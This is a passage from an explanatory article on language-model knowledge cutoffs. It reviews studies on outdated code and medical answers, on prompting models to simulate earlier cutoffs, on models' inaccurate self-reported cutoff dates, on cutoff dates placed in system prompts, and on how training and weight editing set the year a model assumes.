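| CodeGen 350M | 78% | 9% | 25% |
| CodeGen 6B | 90% | 11% | 34% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 87% | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 18% | 37% |

The collection has about twice as much up-to-date code as outdated code, which affects the overall figures. With equal amounts of each, GPT-3.5's overall share would be about 49%.

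When the preceding code was up to date, the seven models chose the newer function in 82 to 91% of the relevant completions. So they must have learned many of the replacements, and the surrounding code determined which version they used, much as the phrase "As of year 2022" did for Llama 2. For the six models with public weights, Wang and colleagues also found that, at the point where the code was cut off, the old function name was more likely after outdated code and the new name was more likely after up-to-date code.

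Some completions may have been outdated because the replacement function was newer than the model's training data, since the study covers about five years of library versions, starting in 2019. Results also varied by library. For PyTorch, 50 to 70% of the relevant completions used the deprecated function, compared with less than 20% for NumPy, a library for numerical work. Wang and colleagues point out that PyTorch moved many functions to a new place in the library without changing how programmers use them. The surrounding code therefore gives little indication of which name is current. This explanation doesn't fit seaborn, a library for charts, where old and new code differ about as much as in NumPy but the deprecated share was 20 to 60%.

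A model given a function's new name may still use the function incorrectly. In one experiment, software replaced the deprecated name with the new one and let the model finish the line. At least 85% of the repaired lines used the new function, but only 31 to 48% matched what the original programmer had written. An exact match is a strict standard, since a different line can work equally well, but the mismatches often involved incorrect arguments (the values passed to the function).

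The models in this study are several generations old. Current coding tools can often read a library's documentation and run the code they write, so these percentages would probably be lower today. The effect of the surrounding code is more likely to persist, so a programmer adding to an old project may benefit from updating a few calls by hand before asking a model to write more.

### Medical guidelines and the lead limit

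A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the newer one. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study listed by the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, compares models on 363 multiple-choice questions about treating COVID-19. The questions cover recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B were right more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose cutoffs are before June 2023, did significantly worse.

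Much of the new advice was probably missing from the two older models' training data. But Llama 2's data ran to September 2022, more than a year after the first version. The version numbers, 5 and 11, suggest that the society revised the guideline several times in between, so some of the new advice may have been in the data but outnumbered by older advice. Adding a date to the questions, as Phan and Nguyen did, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

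The study concludes that the improvement comes from newer data and not just from a larger model. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the models with newer data are also more capable in general. In the Llama family, the study compares a 13B model with a 70B one.

Old text doesn't always determine a model's answer. The newer models usually chose the newer advice, although their training data probably contained both versions. The enormous amount written about COVID-19 treatment and the multiple-choice format may both have helped.

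The blood-lead example from the first section is a clearer case of a missing fact. Pęzik and colleagues date the EU limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood to February 2024, two months after the stated cutoff of Llama 3.1 70B. The training data may have included reports of plans for a new limit, but almost certainly not of its adoption, so adding "As of March 2024" to the question would at best have produced a guess.

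This example also involves jurisdiction, because the model cited US workplace standards, which an EU rule doesn't replace. Even a model that has learned both sets of rules could give the wrong threshold to a user asking about a factory in Poland. Naming the country in the question would fix that error, but only a search or a copy of the regulation could supply the missing limit.

### Asking for an answer from an earlier date

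If a date in the prompt can bring out newer facts, perhaps it can also make a model ignore them. This would help researchers who test models' forecasts on past events, since the models may already have learned the outcomes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with three sets of questions. In one of their two prompts, they told the model that its memory ended on December 31 of a given year and that it had no access to anything later.

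| Type of question | Number | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 675 | Who is the US president? With a cutoff in 2022, the answer is Joe Biden. | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? With a cutoff around 2010, it is the sound of a clock. | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | 689 | When are the Tokyo Olympics? With a cutoff in 2018, the answer is 2020, as planned. | 19.2% |

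For facts and consequences, each question had two possible answers, one for each cutoff, and the model succeeded if it switched answers after reading the instruction. The standard for word meanings was looser. Gao and colleagues used software to measure how similar the model's definition was to the old and new meanings, and counted any relative shift towards the old one as a success, so the 70% may include definitions that moved only slightly.

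Models may have done poorly on consequences because they failed to ignore a later fact or because they didn't recognize that it depended on an event after the cutoff. To give 2020 for the Tokyo Olympics, a model has to ignore the postponement and recognize that it resulted from a pandemic that began after the model's supposed cutoff. Models trained to reason before they answer did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of these questions, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53%. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, succeeded on 13 to 15%. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from not working out which facts depend on later events, although even the best model failed on more than a quarter of the questions.

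Telling an ordinary model to reason can have the opposite effect. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only those of the same questions that their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With a plain cutoff instruction, GPT-4o chose the right answer to 50.5% of the questions about consequences. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered this to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff. The added phrase made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to reason.

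A shorter addition worked better. Asai and colleagues had the model restate its cutoff in one sentence before answering, which raised GPT-4o's success rate to 64.6%, or 66.4% when the model also listed a few relevant facts with their years. Because of the filtering, these results aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, but the differences between prompts are large enough to matter.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events, from the 13th century onwards, had ever occurred. The model could date all of them when given no cutoff, so its failures couldn't come from not knowing about the events. With a plain instruction and a cutoff in the year of the event, it denied the event 67% of the time. With a cutoff nine years earlier, it did so 75% of the time. When it first restated the cutoff and recalled relevant facts, the rate was about 90% regardless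 of how long before the event the cutoff was. However, the correct answer under a cutoff was always "no", so a prompt that just made the model more likely to say "no" would also have raised the rate.

Fine-tuning can also move a model to an earlier period. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers from 2010, its score against that year's answers rose to as much as 2.8 times the original model's. Their questions, like most of the factual questions in the 2025 study, have answers that people wrote down at the time. The training data probably includes who won a competition in 2010, so the model only needs to choose that answer over later ones. To forecast from an earlier date, it would also have to ignore everything it has learned about how events turned out.

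### Forecasts under a pretend cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested whether models can follow an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Nine models estimated probabilities for questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have learned the outcomes. About 275 had been settled after the latest cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups.

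The models still did better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. For business questions it closed 91%, but for politics and geopolitics only 33%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the results of elections and other prominent events too thoroughly to set them aside. The published numbers aren't entirely consistent, so the 48% is best taken as approximate. In the paper's opening figure, the error is 0.11 without the instruction, 0.13 with it and 0.26 on unknown outcomes, which would mean the instruction closed only about 13% of the gap.

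The design may also exaggerate how much knowledge remained. A model that obeyed the instruction had to forecast more than two years ahead on the later questions, which were settled in 2025, but often less than a year ahead on the earlier ones. This could make the later questions harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The human forecasters found both groups of questions about equally difficult, but they had no such restriction.

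One comparison avoids this problem by using the same questions for two models. Questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. On these questions, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21. Its advantage on the late-2024 questions therefore probably came from outcomes it had already learned.

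Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 compared with 0.064), even though DeepSeek-R1 and o3 succeeded on the Olympics type of question. The two tasks differ in what they test. On the Olympics question, a model that reasons carefully can work out that the Games would have gone ahead in 2020, which the test counts as correct. A forecast is a probability, and knowledge of the outcome can move it in the right direction without changing the argument.

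The models' written reasoning rarely showed this. When the researchers asked for an explanation with each forecast, more than 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing from after the supposed cutoff. GPT-4o checked most of them, and it agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample of 36. The gap was still 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

In one obvious lapse, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to use nothing from 2023 or later, yet it gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it had no outcome to recall. It estimated a 67% chance from the usual rate of about one signing a month, but no country signed that June.

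## What models say about their own cutoff

Language models asked for their own knowledge cutoff usually give a date that is too early. Grok-4 gives late 2023, although xAI states November 2024 and the model does well on questions about most of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs and listed the answers beside the developers' dates and the drops they had detected in the models' news scores. The table shows eight of the models.

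| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff | Last detected drop | Months from self-reported to stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | June 2024 | September 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | September 2023 | 24 |
| Grok-4 | October 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | June 2024 | 6 |
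| Kimi K2 | April 2025 | July 2025 | January 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 0 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. For Grok-4, the paper's table gives October 2023 and its text gives November. The stated date for gpt-oss-120b is again the one in OpenAI's model card. For Sonnet 4, the table uses January 2025. The original date was March, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still gave it in July 2025. Using March would widen the gap to 11 months.

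### How often the answer is too early

Developers state a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of those models gave an earlier date than the developer did, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. Among the 17, the median gap is 13 months, though two models have a gap of only one month.

Kimi K2 may not belong among the 17. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists December 2024 as the cutoff for its 2025 versions, a date taken from an aggregator site. December fits the drop in January 2025 better than July does. If it is correct, the model's own answer is four months too late.

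The errors are less one-sided when self-reported cutoffs are compared with the detected drops. Of the 34 models with a detected drop, 20 gave a date at least two months before their last drop and eight gave one at least two months after it. Five were within a month, and Mixtral 8x22B gave only a year. A self-reported cutoff is therefore not a safe minimum either. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gives December 2023 as its cutoff, nine months after its news score fell.

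GPT-4o is the only model whose three dates all fall in the same month, but they are not independent measurements. It declined almost every question about later events. If post-training taught it both to give that date and to refuse questions about anything later, correct answers would drop after that date regardless of what the model had learned. Grok-4, by contrast, declined few questions about events before November 2024, so it answered questions about a whole year of events after its own stated cutoff.

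Newer results from Qian and colleagues are better, with three of the four models giving a date within a month of their stated cutoff. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B again gave their stated dates, and GPT-5 answered October 2024, a month after its stated cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no stated cutoff, answered July 2024.

### No record to consult

A model can't look up when its training data end. The pretraining data are unlikely to include that date, because developers usually announce a model's cutoff after training it. The data do include the cutoffs of older models, in documentation, news reports and copied conversations.

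Developers can add the correct cutoff date during post-training, but don't always. The June 2026 guide reports that the maintainers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, call self-reported cutoffs unreliable because they don't train the models to identify themselves.

The lack of a record explains why a model can be wrong about its cutoff, but not why most of the wrong dates are too early. Random guesses would sometimes fall after the stated cutoff.

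### Thin coverage of the last months

One possible reason models give cutoffs that are too early is that training data contain less text about the final months than about earlier ones. If a model estimates its cutoff from what it remembers, the estimate will fall before the data end.

Base models offer some support for this, because they have had no post-training that could teach them a date. Van Adrichem and colleagues used verb tenses to infer which year each of 13 base models assumes it is. The year was earlier than the end of the training data for eight models, the same for four and later for one. But this measures the year a model treats as the present, and a base model's choice of verb may have little to do with how an assistant answers a question about its cutoff.

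Thin coverage is a poor explanation for the largest errors. Grok-4 still scored well on news from October 2024, a year after the cutoff it gave. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as its cutoff, but its score for November 2024 had almost returned to its early level.

The financial test by Qian and colleagues allows a more direct check because it offers a choice between "know" and "guess" options. The researchers identified the last quarter in which the share of "know" answers stayed above half its level for 2015 to 2020. Similarly, they took the end of the model's actual knowledge to be the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its earlier level and chance.

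| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims to know end | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | October 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Second quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2023 | December 2023 |

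The last two columns should agree if a model works out its cutoff from a sense of which facts it knows. They agree for GPT-5, but Llama's self-reported cutoff comes about nine months after it mostly stops claiming to know things, and DeepSeek's comes before that point. For Llama and DeepSeek at least, the date seems to have another source. The quarters apply only to exact financial figures and are approximate, since a looser threshold widened the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six.

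In LLMLagBench, the last drops for three DeepSeek models, V3 (the March 2025 version), R1 and V3.1, fall within three weeks of each other in July 2024, so their knowledge of the news ends at about the same time. Yet they gave their cutoffs as September 2023, July 2024 and October 2023, respectively. Coverage of recent months can't explain a ten-month difference in their answers.

### Dates from older assistants

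The self-reported dates cluster, with nine of the 35 models giving a date in 2021. These include Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which Pęzik and colleagues list both September 2021 and 2023. Of the nine, only GPT-3.5 Turbo was right, as its stated cutoff is September 2021. The other eight come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the OpenChat project, and their last drops range from January 2023 to June 2024.

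There is a second cluster at October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff. Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral's Ministral 8B, Grok-3 and, according to the table, Grok-4 all gave that month. Their last drops range from January 2023 to January 2025.

Models that give the cutoff of one of two widely used OpenAI models as their own probably learned the date from text. If they estimated their cutoffs from memory, they would be unlikely to agree on those two months. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 when it launched, and people have since posted many of its answers online, including its standard reminders of when its knowledge ended. Developers also use older assistants to write example conversations for post-training, and a new model trained on an example that states an old cutoff learns to repeat that date.

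The clusters alone don't show which stage of training is responsible, since copied conversations can enter through the web crawl as well as through post-training examples. An experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues shows that post-training can have this effect. They fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on example conversations in which they had added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999, which shifted all the years. The year the model then gave as the current one shifted by almost exactly the same amount. They didn't ask the model about its cutoff, but an assistant can pick up that date from its examples too.

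This explanation also accounts for the direction of the error. Text from older assistants can only contain older cutoffs, so a model that imitates it will nearly always give a date that is too early.

### Dates in the system prompt

Four of the six models that matched their stated cutoffs are Llama models, and they probably didn't need to remember the date. Meta's chat template for Llama 3.1, the standard layout in which software passes a conversation to the model, includes the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and a line for today's date. Meta's *Llama 3.3* documentation gives the same format. If Pęzik and colleagues used the standard template, the models only had to copy the answer. This would explain why Llama 3.3 70B gives its official date exactly, although its measured knowledge ends earlier.

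Programmers can easily miss this text because the software adds it automatically. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user rstaruch asked in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour* whether Meta meant to include the two dates, and a member of Meta's Llama organization there confirmed that it did. Another user, yuchenlin, had noticed the lines after an update and reported them in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, where people objected to a hidden default.

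OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss message format similarly recommends a system message that gives the cutoff as June 2024, followed by the current date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b for its cutoff, it answered September 2021. The cutoff line was probably missing from their prompt, leaving the model to answer with a date it had learned in training. The model may instead have ignored the line, but models generally follow such information, as GPT-4o did when Paleka and colleagues gave it a later cutoff.

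A system prompt can also make a model give the wrong date. In the OpenAI developer forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not reliably state later facts. According to dmarkin, OpenAI adds this prompt and the current date even to API requests. OpenAI's documentation gives August 31, 2025, so the model's answer was 14 months too early. Another user got news from as late as June 2025 from the same model without web search.

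One person who replied had reproduced the problem, cited the documented date and promised to "raise this with the team". This person seems to work for OpenAI, though the reply doesn't say so. They suggested that the platform's system prompt could be influencing the answer, but didn't confirm that the prompt contains the wrong date.

A second forum discussion, *Stealth Model Swap?*, concerns GPT-5.5, which also gave June 2024 as its cutoff. According to the June 2026 guide, which cites OpenAI's model page, the cutoff is December 1, 2025, about 17 months later. The user suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model. A reply offered two simpler explanations: the answer was made up or, more likely, the system prompt contained the date.

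These are user reports, and a model's description of its own system prompt isn't proof of what the prompt contains. The system prompt is still the most likely source, because two models with different documented cutoffs gave the same month, which is also the one in OpenAI's example for gpt-oss. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-5.5 received the current date even though they hadn't supplied it, which also fits dmarkin's account. Perhaps someone wrote the line for an earlier model and nobody updated it.

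The guide says never to trust a self-reported cutoff, but it treats dates in developers' system prompts and chat templates as official. If the users are right about GPT-5.4, a date in a system prompt can be as wrong as a made-up date in the model's answer. The developer's documentation for the exact version is a better source.

### The case for guessing later

A model that hasn't been given its cutoff in post-training or the system prompt has to estimate it, and should guess a later date than its memory suggests. If it remembers an event, its training data extend at least that far, unless the event was scheduled in advance or the memory is false. Failing to remember an event is much weaker evidence that the data end before it, because the data may contain only a few early reports of the event. The latest events a model remembers well therefore mark the earliest plausible end of its training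 data, and the real end is probably some months later.

How many months depends on how quickly text about events accumulates and on how much text a model needs before it remembers them. Take the earlier illustration, in which half of the text still to be written about an event appears every 12 months. Suppose a model remembers events well only once a share *q* of their eventual text exists. The correction is then:

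months to add = −12 × log₂(1 − q)

If a model needs a tenth of the eventual text, it should add about two months to the date when its knowledge seems to end. If it needs a quarter, it should add five months, and if it needs half, twelve. For example, the training data of Tern, an invented model, end in March 2025. If Tern needs a quarter of the eventual text, its knowledge would seem to end in October 2024, and adding five months would give the right date.

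For real models, *q* is unknown, and their reports of what they remember are unreliable. In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but reported knowing it only 5% of the time. Two small Qwen models reported knowing roughly 70% of all the facts, but their accuracy was 36 to 37%, not far above chance. A fixed correction would be too small for some models and too large for others. Adding months to a date that a model has copied from its system prompt would also be a mistake, since that date doesn't come from memory.

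Guessing later also helps with only one of the two things people mean by a cutoff. It gives a better estimate of when the training data end but a worse estimate of the period for which the model's answers are dependable, because the model has learned least about the added months. If Tern gave March 2025 without qualification, a user might trust its answer about a law passed that February. A more useful reply would be that its training data probably run into early 2025 but that its knowledge of the last several months is patchy.

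A model that puts its cutoff too early may withhold facts it has learned, as GPT-5.4 reportedly did, while one that puts it too late may treat its ignorance of an event as evidence that the event never happened. Giving a range and acknowledging that the training data contains less about the final months reduces both risks.

Meta's template and OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss put the cutoff in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to estimate it. This is better than an estimate when the date is right. If the date is wrong, the model may still recall later events, which is good evidence against the prompt. For example, clear recall of news from June 2025 is a reason to reject a stated cutoff of June 2024.

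## What year a model takes it to be

When the prompt contains no date, the year a model assumes has to come from training. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this year by the verb tense a model uses after a given year and by the year it names when asked. The two results usually agree in a finished assistant, but they come from different stages of training, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

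### The year at which the verb changes

The *associative current year* is the first year for which a model gives the past tense a lower probability than the present or future when continuing the sentence "In [year] there". The researchers fill in one year after another and record the probabilities of five possible next words. They add the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present or future. Present and future share a group because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

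The table gives made-up probabilities for Tern, the invented model whose training data end in March 2025.

| Year in the sentence | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 2023 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2024 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2025 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 2026 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

Tern's associative current year is 2025, but the totals for 2024 are close. Moving 0.03 of the probability from the past verbs to the others would change the result to 2024. A finer version of the test uses the prompt "In [year] [month] there" to look for the month of the switch.

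The switch reflects the training text, in which people mostly write about a year in the present tense during that year and in the past tense afterwards. Past-tense verbs therefore take over as later text about the year accumulates. OLMo 2 shows the effect well because Ai2 pretrained it in two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture. After the long stage, the associative year was 2021 for the 1B model and 2022 for the 7B model. After the short stage, it was 2023 and 2024, respectively. It stayed fairly stable within each stage and through post-training.

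Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted verbs in samples of the text from both stages. When they counted only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs, they found the switch at 2020 in the text from the long stage and at 2024 in the text from the short one. When they counted any sentence containing "in [year]" and one of the verbs, they found it at 2017 and 2023. Neither count predicts the models' years exactly, but in both counts the switch moves later from the long stage to the short one, as it does in the models.

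This origin may also explain why a base model's associative year tends to be earlier than the end of its data. Much of the text that looks back on a year has yet to appear when the year ends, so text in a crawl still tends to use the present tense for the year that has just ended.

The researchers also tried six other openings, including one about a magic show, and used a dictionary to classify the many verbs that could follow. The tense again changed from past to present as the year increased. They then tried twelve pairs of sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The city was crowded in 2021" and "The city is crowded in 2021". In all six models they tested, both sentences became more probable towards the end of the training data and much less probable after it. Since the fall affects both tenses, it may mostly reflect how seldom the training text mentions later years,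 so this test is weaker evidence for a change of tense.

The effect disappears when the sentence names an event instead of a year. Given "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", versions of OLMo 2 with data to 2023 were still more likely to use the past tense, although those Games took place in 2026. The same happened across 29 events from 2010 to 2028. The associative year therefore reflects a link between written years and verb tense, and doesn't show that the model places events correctly in time.

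### The year a model names

The *declarative current year* is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten direct prompts, rounded to a whole year. The researchers generate each response by always picking the most probable token. Post-trained models get questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?", while base models get text to continue, such as "Today, the year is".

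The table shows how the result changed during OLMo 2 1B's training. The spread is the standard deviation of the ten answers, and the last column is the average probability of the year the model named.

| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Most frequent year in that stage's data | Declarative year | Spread in years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, long stage | 2008 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4% |
| Pretraining, short stage | 2010 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6% |
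| Ai2's SFT | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 60% |
| The researchers' own SFT | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 48% |
| The same SFT without years | None | 2021 | 0 | 19% |

Before SFT, the model's answers varied widely. They averaged 2011 with a spread of 15 years, but 2011 itself might not have been among them. After SFT, every prompt produced 2023, in the 7B model as well, and later post-training steps hardly changed this.

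SFT could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions or because the example conversations contain many mentions of 2023. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the training after deleting every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. This model named 2021 on the nine prompts that produced a year. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the model needed the years in the examples to answer 2023. The 2021 answers could come from pretraining or from undated clues in the remaining conversations, such as mentions of recent products, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

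The year-shifting experiment from the previous section confirms how much the examples matter. It used eight versions of the training set, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven of the resulting models had exactly the intended declarative year, including one intended to have 2223, and the eighth was one year off.

### Evidence of different mechanisms

Two measurements could give the same year but depend on different parts of a model. To find the part that controls verb tense, the researchers ran OLMo 2 7B on two sentences with different years and copied a small part of the activations from one run into the other. If the copied part carries the relevant information, the verb should change to match the year in the sentence it was copied from.

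They found that a single direction in the activations was enough, so they had to replace only one number. The replacement works at the last token of the year (the final digit) in layers 4 to 22. A random direction, used as a control, gave the expected tense in only 14% of the pairs, the share in which both years call for the same tense anyway. Copying from sentences such as "In Amsterdam there" didn't work reliably either. Copying from a number in a sum, such as the 1953 in "16 * 1850 + 1953 is", succeeded more than 90% of the time in several early layers, so in those layers the model apparently treats anything that looks like a year as one.

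The researchers also switched off parts of the calculation, five layers at a time, to see which ones the answer depends on. Verb tense depended most on the early layers at the year and the late layers at the end of the sentence. Earlier research had found a similar pattern when models recall facts such as a country's capital. The model gathers information about the country at the point where the country's name appears, then uses it at the end of the sentence to produce the answer.

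The researchers found no such pattern for the declarative year. They tested four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", each with ten sets of example questions or dates in front. The important tokens and layers were similar within a wording but differed between wordings. The first token often had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time. The researchers attribute this to the attention-sink effect, in which models direct a lot of attention to the start of a text whatever is there.

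This is good evidence that the two tasks don't share the mechanism found for verb tense, but weaker evidence that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism, because the tests used only four wordings. They also seem to have used the base version of OLMo 2 7B, since the paper uses that name for the base model elsewhere and the prompts needed examples to make the model produce a year. A base model has no stable declarative year yet. A search in the post-trained model, where all ten prompts give 2023, might find more structure.

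### Changing the year with a system prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo 2 1B with system prompts of the form "The current year is 2041", using every year from 1900 to 2250. One version had been trained on example conversations that began with a system prompt giving the year as 2023, and the other on the same conversations without that prompt.

The version trained with the system prompt had the right declarative year for 94.6% of the target years, with an average error of 0.45 years. The version trained without it was right for 50.7%, with an average error of 6.82 years. Models therefore learn to use a date in the system prompt much better if their training examples include one. But the associative year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases with that training and 1.4% without it.

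The prompt is more useful for realistic dates than those two low figures suggest. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only the twelve target years in that range. The 1.7% rate is six matches out of 351, or half of those twelve. If the associative year had never moved, it would have matched once. So the prompt can apparently shift the year implied by the verb tense by a few years, which is what someone using a model in 2026 needs. It fails for targets such as 1988 or 2223, which make up most of the test but which few operators would set.

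The researchers repeated the prompting test on OLMo 2 7B and on nine models from two newer families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
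| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The prompt didn't reliably move any model's associative year, but the contrast with the declarative year is much less regular than in OLMo 2 1B. For three of the four Gemma models, the prompt usually failed to set the declarative year too. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year followed the prompt more often than the declarative year did. Model size doesn't predict either result well. Qwen 3.5 27B did best on both measures. Judged by verb tense, it matched over half of the targets, far more than would be possible if the prompt could shift the year by only a few years. This experiment doesn't show whether larger commercial models would do better still or behave like Gemma 3 27B.

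A date in the system prompt can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the same undated test questions while changing only the date in the system prompt, from January 1 to December 31, 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by an average of 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on school mathematics problems. Because these figures compare the extremes of a whole year, the usual difference between two dates is smaller. No date was consistently better, and in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy by about as much as changing the date. The models were therefore probably reacting to small changes in the prompt rather than to the time of year.

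Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 had the current date even when they left the system prompt empty. When asked what year it is, such a model gives the date its provider has inserted, so it is hard to measure what year a commercial model would state from its training alone.

### Changing the weights

Training and editing can have a larger effect than a prompt because they change the model itself. The researchers tried both on OLMo 2 1B with eight target years. The table compares the associative year after prompting, after SFT on examples with shifted years, and after an edit aimed at verb tense. The last column gives the declarative year after that edit.

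| Target | Associative year, prompt | Associative year, shifted SFT | Associative year, tense edit | Declarative year, tense edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 | 2023 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2023 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 | 2023 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 | 2023 |
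| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 | 2022 |

Shifted SFT matched the target year exactly only for 2029. Van Adrichem and colleagues consider it slightly more promising than prompting because it also came within three years of the 2017 and 2041 targets. But the associative year was 2020 for all four of the earlier targets, so it was close to 2017 only by coincidence.

The results for 2041 and 2058 also look better than they are, because the definition uses only the first year at which the tense switches and ignores later years. The researchers also computed the average of −ln *p* over all years from 1900 to 2250, where *p* is the probability of the correct tense for the target, counting only past and present or future verbs. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always splits the probability evenly scores 0.69. The models shifted to 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, so they must have strongly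 favoured the wrong tense for many of the years tested, even though their first switch was close to the target.

Weight editing, which directly changes selected weights to replace particular associations, worked much better. For the associative year, the researchers used MEMIT, which spreads many small changes over several layers. They edited the links between years and tenses with sentences such as "In 2015 he" and tested the result with "there", so the edit had to carry over to a different sentence. The associative year matched five of the eight targets exactly and came within six years of the others. The scores for all years were between 0.00 and 0.10, so nearly the whole pattern of tenses had moved.

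But the edited models still named 2022 or 2023 as the current year. The reverse edit used ROME, a method for altering a single fact, to change how the model completes "The current year is". It set the declarative year correctly for all eight targets but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. The researchers report the two edits separately. Applying both to one model might change both years, but someone would still have to keep the two settings in agreement.

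All of the fine-tuning and editing used a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny compared with current assistants. The separation between the two years is well established in that model, and the prompting results suggest that it exists in some larger open models. Its strength in models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra is unknown.

### Verb tense compared with perplexity

The associative year can help date a model's training data. Across 13 base models, it differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The version with months had an average error of 0.75 years. However, many of the 13 models share their data, so the table groups them by training set and gives average errors in months, calculated from the published results.

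| Training data | Models | Tense, by year | Tense, by month | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| OLMo | 1 | 12 | 1–2 | 36 |
| Falcon RW | 1 | 24 | 8–9 | 36–37 |
| RedPajama | 1 | 24 | 5 | 48 |
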